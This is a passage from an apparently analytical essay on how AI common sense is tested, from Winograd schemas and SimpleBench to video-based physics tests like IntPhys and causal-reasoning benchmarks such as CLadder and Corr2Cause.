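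Levesque also ruled out schemas in which the changed word itself gives away the answer. His rules exclude a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also exclude one about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Davis, who wrote most of the published schemas, managed about three an hour.

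For several years the test looked very difficult. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent on a preliminary set of similar questions. Most of the others relied on knowledge entered by hand, but their makers had entered only what the published examples required, and the programs did no better than chance on new ones. Scores then rose quickly. In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5 per cent on 273 of the original sentences with a language model, and by November another group had reached 90.1 per cent. In most studies, people score between 90 and 96 per cent on tests of this kind.

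Some of the sentences were easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" means. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273, or 13.6 per cent. That is too few to explain a score of 90 per cent, but it shows that even experts missed some shortcuts. The rule against word association was also designed with crude statistics in mind, such as counting search results for a phrase, whereas a large language model learns much subtler relations among words.

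Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, were among the co-authors who declared it defeated. They concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense. They wrote that they had been wrong to assume that a machine must use common sense for a task because people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would solve the challenge without solving the problem of understanding.

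However, the machines' success on the test does not by itself show that they lacked common sense. Kocijan and colleagues offer some further evidence. Systems that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice, and scores fell considerably when Elazar and colleagues (2021) used stricter scoring and removed some of the help from training. But those experiments tested systems given extra training on similar sentences. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis did not cover systems trained only to predict text. One of these, GPT-3, scored 88.3 per cent in 2020, but that score is also hard to interpret because the sentences had been on the web for years by then.

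### WinoGrande

WinoGrande was an attempt to repair the test by making it much larger and filtering out the shortcuts. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences under rules close to Levesque's. The researchers then trained many simple classifiers on a language model's representations of the sentences and removed the questions that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, because a question that such simple programs could answer probably contained a giveaway. This left 12,282 questions.

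The filter for statistical shortcuts often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the remaining questions no longer had their partner sentence. This partly undid Levesque's original protection against shortcuts, because a rule that ignored the changed word no longer had to get one sentence wrong for every one it got right.

Bad questions also got through. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because either the tables or the tablecloths "were square", though the sentence already says which are square. In another, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves, which a system can answer by word association. In a third, two people choose a knife over a gun for a duel because one of the weapons "could partially injure them", a phrase whose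 meaning is unclear. People scored 94 per cent on WinoGrande, and by 2021 a system called UNICORN had reached about 91.

### What a tester has to choose

Winograd schemas offer a choice of two answers, which makes marking trivial but also lets a system score points without being able to explain its answers. Open answers reveal more, but someone has to judge them. Kocijan and colleagues recommend longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a whole document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They found few such tests. Of the 48 tasks labelled as common sense in Big-Bench, a large collection of tasks, only one allowed open answers.

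AI systems may learn a test's questions if they are published, but outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. Critics could point out the mistake in WinoGrande's question about square tablecloths because the question was public. In 2024, SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, was advertised as fully private and vetted by people with doctorates, so users have to trust the vetting.

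Human baselines can mislead too. SimpleBench's early page claimed that English speakers could score over 90 per cent, but its makers then measured an average of 83.7. The problem is worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Its leaderboard gives people 100 per cent, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues from the test's technical paper that the figure should be about 53. A score of 100 is reasonable as a measure of whether some people can solve each puzzle, but not as an estimate of how one person will score. Using an exceptional person as the standard causes a different problem. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the successor test originally compared players with the second-best human, and that in at least one level this meant an unlucky early choice made the best score impossible, however well someone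 played afterwards.

Test designers also choose between asking a system for a fact and checking whether it applies that fact. "Does a car have to be at the car wash to get washed?" tests whether a system knows the fact. In February 2026, a question that required applying the same fact became famous.

### Whether to walk to the car wash

The Taiwanese journalist 柯 (2026) reports in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* that a user of the social network X asked ChatGPT how to get to a car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT recommended walking, because the distance was short and the car might get dirty on the way. A Taiwanese influencer repeated the question and got the same advice from ChatGPT, but Google's Gemini told him to drive and asked whether he planned to wash the car by telekinesis. Other people said ChatGPT had answered them correctly.

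*BrainBench* (2026) cites a test by Opper AI in which most of 53 models made the mistake of recommending walking. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small ones or ones with "thinking" switched off, which answer without first working through the problem in text. Some people on social media blamed the question for being unclear, which seems a weak excuse, since the user says he wants his car washed.

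A model that answers "walk" to the car wash question may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times under each of six conditions. With the question alone, the model was wrong every time. When instructed to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 17 times out of 20. Giving it details about the user, including where the car was parked, produced only 6 right answers out of 20. The more successful instructions didn't say that the car must be at the car wash, so the model must have known this already. The remedy may be less reliable in practice, since the follow-up *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the benefit weakens when the instruction is one of many in a real product.

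Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, turned the idea into SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 questions. Each question asks for help with something impossible and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not produce a plan.

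Claude Opus 4.7, the best of twelve models, passed 54.8 per cent of the questions, GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest, passed 8.8 per cent. Models failed more often on questions that contained more numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the task without raising any problem in 31.1 per cent of cases, and in another 13.5 per cent it identified the problem but went ahead anyway. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 failed more often in the second way than the first, doing so on 44 per cent of all questions. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts without the task, the models that had gone along with the plan could often supply them.

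These percentages don't measure how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed, and made the trap less obvious in questions that were too easy for it. They say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses. The experiment does show that a model can have a piece of everyday knowledge and still not use it, which a quiz about facts would not detect.

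This matters for Gärdenfors's claim that AI systems lack common sense. Common sense usually includes applying what one knows to ordinary situations, so a system that recommends walking has failed, even if it can state facts about car washes. But this failure is much less deep than never having learned how the world works, and it should be easier to fix. Wu and colleagues got much better results just by changing the instructions.

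### SimpleBench in 2026

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a broader test, with questions about space, time and social situations as well as verbal traps. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 six-option questions and scores each model by its average over five runs. The standard prompt tells the model to think step by step and always pick the most realistic answer. This helps the model avoid the traps, but people asking about car washes don't usually include such instructions.

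| | Score (per cent) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 16.7 | one option in six |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.7 | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| o1-preview | 41.7 | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| Claude Fable | 81.9 | SimpleBench, 2026 |
| Nine people | 83.7 | SimpleBench |

GPT-4o mini scored worse than random guessing, presumably because the wrong options were attractive. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored barely above chance. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks leaderboards in a newsletter, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable had taken first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had scored 79.6 per cent.

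Whether any system has now passed the human average is less certain. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, lists leaderboard scores from 8 September, which it marks as unverified: 86.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5 for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6 for GPT-6 Astra. The introduction on SimpleBench's own page still says that people beat every model tested, but it has been out of date before. In November 2025 it described 13 tested models, including o1-preview at 41.7 per cent, while the leaderboard directly below it had 51 entries, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4.

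The dispute over a few percentage points hardly matters, because the human figure is so rough. Tabbit reports that the nine people answered 25 questions each, or 225 in total. With 83.7 per cent correct, the standard error is √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the average for similar people could easily lie between 79 and 89 per cent. This calculation treats the answers as independent and the nine people as a random sample, and both assumptions make the figure look more exact than it is. The leading models of 2026 score about the same as these nine people, and the much larger gap of 2024 has closed.

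It is also odd for one adult in six to get a common-sense question wrong. If nearly all adults share the knowledge, those who fail have presumably misread the question or fallen for a trap in it, so the test also measures attention. Kocijan and colleagues took a narrower view of what belongs in such a test. They objected when other researchers proposed turning brainteasers into Winograd schemas, saying this was not at all what the creators of the challenge had in mind.

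### Irony and other people's beliefs

SimpleBench mixes its social questions with the rest, so its total score does not measure how well a system understands people. Winograd schemas are little help, since only one of them involves reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs. Psychologists have better tests, such as the false-belief task, in which someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and another person moves it. A child who understands beliefs will say that the first person will look in the original place.

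In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that a correct answer to such a task can be misleading. In the original story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that a person who read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate, although the popcorn was now visible.

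*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better than people at recognising irony. This counts against Gärdenfors's example of sarcasm as something AI systems can't grasp, at least in short written stories. GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker offends someone without knowing a relevant fact. In one such story, a guest insults some curtains that her friend has just bought. GPT-4 could usually tell that the remark was hurtful, but would not say whether the guest knew that the curtains were new. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, it answered correctly. As with the car wash, the model could make the inference but did not show this when asked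 the question in its ordinary form. The models dated from 2023, and short stories leave out tone of voice, faces and the people's earlier dealings with each other.

### Whether people and machines fail the same questions

People and AI systems can get the same score on a test while making different mistakes. Suppose a group of people and an AI system each get 90 per cent on a test of 200 questions, so that each fails 20. If they fail the same 20, the questions may be ambiguous or difficult. If their failures are unrelated, we would expect them to share only about two (20 × 20 / 200), and the system would be failing about 18 questions that people find easy. The system would be much harder to rely on in the second case, because a person could not guess where it would go wrong.

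The published totals do not settle which case is closer to the truth. SimpleBench's 225 human answers come to about one for each of its 213 questions, and a single answer can't show whether people generally find a question difficult. IBM's article gives no count to support its assumption that a human reader will most likely say "drive". The comparison by Strachan and colleagues is more informative because it separates the kinds of question. GPT-4 did better than people on irony and worse on faux pas, which fits the uneven pattern Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect of AI, though this is only one model on a handful of tests. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same questions to a few hundred people, run each model many times, and compare the answers question by question.

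## Testing expectations about the physical world

Babies know a good deal about objects before they can answer questions. They learn some of it by dropping spoons, pushing cups and falling over, and some people conclude that a machine without a body cannot learn to understand causes. Gärdenfors draws on this idea when he compares AI systems with two-year-olds. According to Lund University, AI systems also compare badly with crows, which bend wire to reach food, because AI does not understand cause and effect in the physical world.

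### What a body or a camera could add

A child who drops a spoon sees the result of her own intervention. She also feels the spoon's weight, which she couldn't do by watching a video. The computer scientist Ron Brachman, interviewed in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), says that young children gradually learn generalities about the world through trial and error, drawing on a very large amount of data from their senses and from handling things.

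Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that text alone will not bring machines to human-level intelligence, because it leaves out most of what people and animals learn by observing the world. He thinks AI systems should learn world models by predicting what happens next in data such as video, and then use those models to plan. A camera can supply the perception LeCun emphasizes, whereas Gärdenfors's examples involve a child's own falls and throws.

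If understanding objects requires a body, a system that only watches videos should fail the tests that babies pass, but if LeCun is right, it should do well on them, and better than systems that learned mainly from text.

### Measuring surprise

Psychologists test babies by showing them an event that breaks a physical rule, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and a similar event that doesn't. If the babies look longer at the impossible event, the psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this violation-of-expectation method to V-JEPA, a neural network built to a design by LeCun, who co-authored the paper.

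V-JEPA is trained on videos with parts hidden. One part of the network, the encoder, turns what is left of a video into a list of numbers called a representation. Another part, the predictor, estimates the representation of what was hidden. Because the network doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves. The training videos showed things like sports, cooking and people handling objects, and nobody labelled any event as possible or impossible.

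The test then works as follows.

1. The researchers take two videos that are identical except for one event. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side. In the other, it never comes out.
2. V-JEPA receives the first few frames and predicts the representation of the frames that follow.
3. The encoder produces the representation of the frames that really follow. The surprise is the distance between the two, S = Σ |ẑᵢ − zᵢ|, where ẑᵢ are the predicted numbers and zᵢ the actual ones.
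4. The researchers repeat this along the whole video and average the results.
5. The system scores a point if the impossible video has the higher average. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

"Surprise" here just means prediction error. An impossible video might also produce a larger error for a reason unrelated to physics, such as an odd patch of colour, so Garrido and colleagues ran the same test on untrained networks. These mostly scored close to 50 per cent, but they reached 58 per cent on one set of videos about whether objects have enough support. Those videos evidently contained some cue that a network could detect without training.

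### What V-JEPA learned by watching

V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a test with simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on a second test, GRASP, and 62 per cent on a third, InfLevel-lab. A network that predicts pixels did barely better than the untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison with the language models is inexact. They don't predict video, so the researchers showed them both videos and asked which was impossible.

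V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent is a serious problem for the claim that such knowledge requires a body, because the model has never handled an object. A version trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos scored over 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys, although the training procedure repeated those hours until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. Garrido and colleagues also see the result as a challenge to the theory that an understanding of objects has to be built in from the start. It shows that one learning system can manage without inborn knowledge of objects, but babies may still have some.

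The results were much weaker for events in which objects affect each other. In a more detailed analysis, V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the rule that one object cannot pass through another. These are the most obviously causal items in the set, because they involve one object acting on another, as when a collision makes something move, whereas a vanishing ball violates a regularity about single objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest several explanations: collisions may be rare in the training videos, the network handles only three or four seconds at a time, or a system may have to interact with objects itself to learn about interactions. The last explanation is a narrower form of the embodiment argument. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, also raises doubts about whether visual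 data is enough.

### IntPhys 2 and its human baseline

V-JEPA's success on IntPhys prompted a harder test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 realistic videos made with a video-game engine. Each lasts about ten seconds, with shadows, cluttered backgrounds and often a moving camera. Every scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either carries straight on or changes course. Carrying straight on is possible only without the brick, and changing course is possible only with it. A system that finds any sudden turn surprising will be right when the path is clear and wrong when the brick is there, just as a program that ignores the changed word in a Winograd schema gets only one of the two sentences right.

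| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on the old test but 54 per cent on the new one, so whatever it had learned did not carry over to realistic scenes. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, did only slightly better. The new test's makers kept the answers to the held-out set secret, so no model could have learned them.

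The human score of about 96 per cent is a majority vote among three people. If their mistakes were independent, one person alone would score about 89 per cent. The models also had an advantage in the main set, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result, usually from about a dozen runs. Even with these two differences taken into account, the models scored far below people.

The reason for the gap is less clear. IntPhys 2 is designed to put more demand on short-term memory, and every scene involves something going out of view. A system that handles only a few seconds of video at a time may lose track of the brick before the ball arrives, so it could fail even if it has the right expectation about bricks. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

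### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Surprise tests measure how well a system predicts events, not how it makes those predictions. A system can predict accurately without knowing the underlying cause. Johannes Kepler, for example, found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

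Extending a planet's past orbit and applying Newton's law give the same predictions as long as nobody interferes, but the law can also predict the effects of an intervention. If a planet moves in a circle of radius r and the sun's mass suddenly doubles, the pull doubles while the planet's speed is at first unchanged, so the planet falls inwards to a distance of r/3 from the sun before it swings out again. A system that extends the old curve would still predict the original circle.

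Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which of these a neural network learns. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a little extra training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. A network that already relied on masses, distances and velocities should have needed little more data, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They repeated the exercise with thousands of other solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense.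 One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and ignored distance altogether. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and so can't be worked out from its positions, which means the network may have lacked the information needed to recover the law. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem in two ways. They included two known forces from each test system in the extra training, enough to determine the product of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, each of which visibly moves the other, but that network failed to recover the law too.

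Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well and still miss the underlying structure. After training on lists of moves, networks could nearly always name a legal next move. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the whole board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was its original task. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the team was asking whether AI has already made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether it ever could.

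### Kepler's ellipses as a world model

The most detailed reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found a problem with its input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which was random at the start. The initial codes therefore didn't show that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and even after days of training the network had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that cannot measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

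Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on plain numbers, adding noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the networks could use. Networks that used 100 positions stored the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Networks that used only two stored the force better (about 0.999) than the measurements of the ellipse.

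The reason lies in Newton's equation. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions supply everything on the right except a(t), so a network with nothing else to go on has to work out the acceleration. A network with 100 positions can fit the whole curve instead, and it was better at predicting far ahead. For its training task, then, learning ellipses was the sensible choice.

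In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a system can have a world model that isn't Newton's. Most people can predict the flight of a ball, probably without solving equations. This seems right, and it matters for common sense, because Newton's law is a much higher standard than the knowledge nearly all adults share. But people who can catch a ball also know roughly what will happen if somebody hits it with a bat. A network that only continues ellipses has no equivalent knowledge. Liu and his co-authors make a similar point in their paper, where they call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

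Their repair also has limits. The sun had the same mass in every orbit, so their networks could not have learned how force depends on mass. Finding the force among a network's internal numbers does not prove that the network uses it. The researchers limited the input to two positions because they already knew Newton's equation. Liu's own suggestion to train on more varied tasks looks more promising as a general remedy, since ellipses don't help predict most kinds of motion.

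### Swinging lamps and drifting pendulums

The results of a newer experiment are more favorable to video models. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six networks that generate video from a picture, using 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The networks received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's movement. The training rewarded only a match with the videos and included no physical law.

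All six networks learned that the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural rhythm. Five also learned that a pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7 per cent longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect was barely visible in the training videos, since the terms responsible for it made up only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement. Li and colleagues also halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through a video. The best network followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately, although the training videos contained none.

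The networks therefore answered questions about interventions after only watching videos. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the ceiling's movement came from earthquake records and did not depend on the lamp, so each training video was in effect an experiment that somebody else had carried out. A learner needs to run its own experiments, as a child does by dropping a spoon, only when it cannot watch someone else's.

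Before this extra training, none of the six could produce a normal swing, despite all their earlier training on video. After it, one network given a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees generated a lamp that stayed there instead of swinging. When given two seconds of real swinging, the same network continued the motion with the right timing. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the law but could not work out the lamp's state from a still picture. A test that used only still pictures would therefore have missed what the network had learned.

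Predictions that are good over short periods can also go wrong over longer ones, because a system that continues from its own predictions builds on their errors. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a small V-JEPA 2 network to predict a pendulum's motion one 0.05-second step ahead, then let it run for 400 steps. Its typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees. A version that calculated the motion from a learned energy function was off by about 13 degrees. The researchers had supplied the form of the equations, so the improvement came partly from human knowledge of physics.

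### Physical knowledge from text

Language models do badly on IntPhys 2, which asks them to judge videos, but this may be a weakness in perception. They do much better when the situation is described in words. On SimpleBench, a text benchmark that includes some questions about objects in space, the leading models of 2026 roughly match people overall. Many of these models also trained on images, so the result doesn't show what a model could achieve with text alone. But it counts against the idea that a system must have handled cups and ice cubes to answer questions about them.

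Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models can surely state Newton's law when asked, so they seem to have failed to recognise that it applied, like the models that recommended walking to the car wash. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models had to write out hundreds of numbers as text, although a short program could have calculated them.

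None of the systems in these studies has a body, yet between them they have learned that hidden objects still exist, how a lamp responds to an earthquake, and a good deal about everyday objects. Physical knowledge therefore doesn't always require a body. Whether a system has to push objects around to learn what happens when they come into contact is still open. The 2026 video models that Li and colleagues tested on a rocking block also had trouble with brief impacts. Being able to act may not be enough. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), five leading language models could explore unfamiliar grid worlds by acting in them, but 517 people still did far better.

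## Testing causal questions put in words

A question in words doesn't require the system to interpret a video, but the system may be able to answer it without causal reasoning. People have written down a vast number of causal facts, so a language model may answer that smoking causes lung cancer simply because the claim appears in thousands of texts. In 2023 two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from such questions.

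### The dispute of 2023

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and three co-authors gave language models the names of two things, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which affects the other. The models saw no measurements, but *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did better than traditional statistical methods, which work from the measurements. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that GPT models also beat earlier methods on Kıcıman's counterfactual questions.

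These results are useful however the models reach their answers. Observational data often doesn't show which of two variables causes the other, so analysts have to decide from what they already know. A model that can supply the direction does work that statistical programs do badly. But success at naming familiar causes doesn't show that a model could work out unfamiliar ones.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models only repeat causal knowledge. They start from the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations alone almost never determine what an intervention would do. Language models learn from observed text and nobody builds structural equations into them, yet they sometimes answer causal questions correctly. The paper's explanation, which is consistent with the theorem, is that the text may itself contain statements about causes.

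Their example is a finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. If wealth explains both, the causal model has the same form as the habit world of the vitamin pill, with wealth as the confounder. We therefore can't tell from records of chocolate and prizes alone what would happen if a government made everyone eat chocolate.

A second model can have a single variable, W, whose value is the causal diagram of the first. Anyone who observes W learns that wealth affects both chocolate and prizes and that chocolate does not affect prizes, so making people eat more chocolate would not increase the number of prizes. Zečević and colleagues call the second model "meta" because observing it answers questions about interventions in the first. An encyclopedia article that explains the chocolate finding provides the same information as W. A language model that trains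 on many such articles learns correlations between causal facts, and it can use them to give the right answer without analyzing data on chocolate or prizes.

The argument so far resembles what Pearl told Mackenzie in the same year about causal information in text, but Zečević and colleagues go further. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it lowered the training error. They say that proving this would require finding the models behind the causal statements in the training text, showing that those statements are the answers that minimize the training error, and showing that language models give those answers. They regard the first two steps as infeasible or "fiendishly difficult" and test only the third. However, a system that worked out the answers rather than repeating them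 would also pass that test.

They also suggest that understanding means learning from measurements rather than from reading an article. That standard is demanding because, as they note, people usually just remember that it gets colder higher up instead of looking at any records.

The experiments by Zečević and colleagues support the parrot view for older models, but less well for GPT-4. The simplest questions had the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45 per cent of the 20 questions right, while a program that always answered yes would have got 75 per cent. GPT-4 got all 20. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had been trained on the questions, since an earlier version of their paper was online. But they also tried six short chains of invented words such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of these right and GPT-4 got all six. Six questions are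 very few, but because the words were invented, GPT-4 could not have learned from any text what a Quab causes. GPT-4's only two mistakes in this part of the experiment came on chains that included real things, such as melting poles, where it tended to bring in outside knowledge instead of using only the information in the question.

Zečević and colleagues make a stronger point about the pairs of names that Kıcıman's group used. The collection has 108 pairs, and its makers do not guarantee that all the answers are correct. One pair consists of the week of a measurement, from 1 to 14, and the protein content of a cow's milk that week. It is hard to say what a "correct" answer to this would prove. Zečević and colleagues say that their results complement Kıcıman's and do not contradict them. This seems fair, since Kıcıman's group shows that the models know many causal facts, and Zečević's group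 doubts that they can do more.

### CLadder and Corr2Cause

To settle the matter, researchers needed questions that nobody could answer from memory. Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two large sets in 2023.

CLadder has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three rungs of the ladder of causation. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program produces each question by starting with a causal diagram of yes-or-no variables, choosing a query, calculating the answer and turning everything into English with a template. The question states the diagram and all the numbers needed to answer it, so, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, CLadder measures how well a model reasons formally once it has the information.

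Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint a CLadder question about patients, some of whom a doctor has assigned to a drug treatment.

| | Not assigned | Assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Take all the assigned drugs | 18% | 59% |
| Have freckles | 30% | 29% |

The question is whether taking all the assigned drugs will increase the chance of freckles. One cannot simply compare patients who take the drugs with patients who don't, because an unobserved factor may affect both drug-taking and freckles. But the assignment affects freckles only through the drugs, so it can stand in for an experiment. It raises the share of patients who take the drugs by 41 percentage points and lowers the share with freckles by one point. The effect of taking the drugs is therefore

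(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.01 / 0.41 ≈ −0.024.

The answer to whether the drugs make freckles more likely is no. Taking them lowers the chance of freckles by about 2.4 percentage points, at least among patients who take them only when assigned to. Statisticians call the assignment an instrumental variable. Anybody who ignored the numbers would probably also say no, because drugs don't normally give people freckles.

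In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 62 per cent and the much smaller LLaMA scored 44 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so GPT-4's score is what a system would get by answering about 24 per cent of the questions correctly and guessing the rest. Familiar words may have helped GPT-4 with some of that 24 per cent.

Corr2Cause removes the familiar words. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced it with over 200,000 items, each of which gives some correlations and a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim follows. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, there are no other variables, and the claim is that A causes C. If C caused both A and B, or if one of them caused C and C caused the other, A and B would be correlated with each other. The only possibility left is that A and B both cause C, so the claim follows.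 If the item gave only the correlation between A and C, the claim would not follow, because C might cause A instead.

The language models of 2023 did little better than chance on Corr2Cause. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that some older networks answered "no causation" to every item and had F1 scores below 5 per cent. F1 combines the share of a model's yes answers that are correct with the share of the true cases it finds, so a model that always says no scores close to zero. Training on Corr2Cause items raised one network's score to 95 per cent. But *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes how trained models failed again when testers changed the variable names or the wording. Neither change affects which conclusions follow, so the models had evidently learned something about how the items looked.

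### Reading data with and without code

Later tests give models actual data. Du and colleagues built CausalPitfalls around well-known statistical traps such as Simpson's paradox, in which a relation in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. In their example, patients who take a drug recover more often overall, but the drug harms both the young and the old. Age is the confounder, so a doctor should use the figures for each age group.

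The benchmark has 15 challenges with simulated data. Each question comes in five versions. The easiest names the confounder and mentions Simpson's paradox, and the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. In one condition the model answers from the raw data, and in the other it writes a program to analyse the data and answers from the results. GPT-4o marked the answers against a list of criteria, and its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11 per cent of the maximum mark.

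| Model | Reading the data (% of marks) | Running code (% of marks) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4 | 7.7 |

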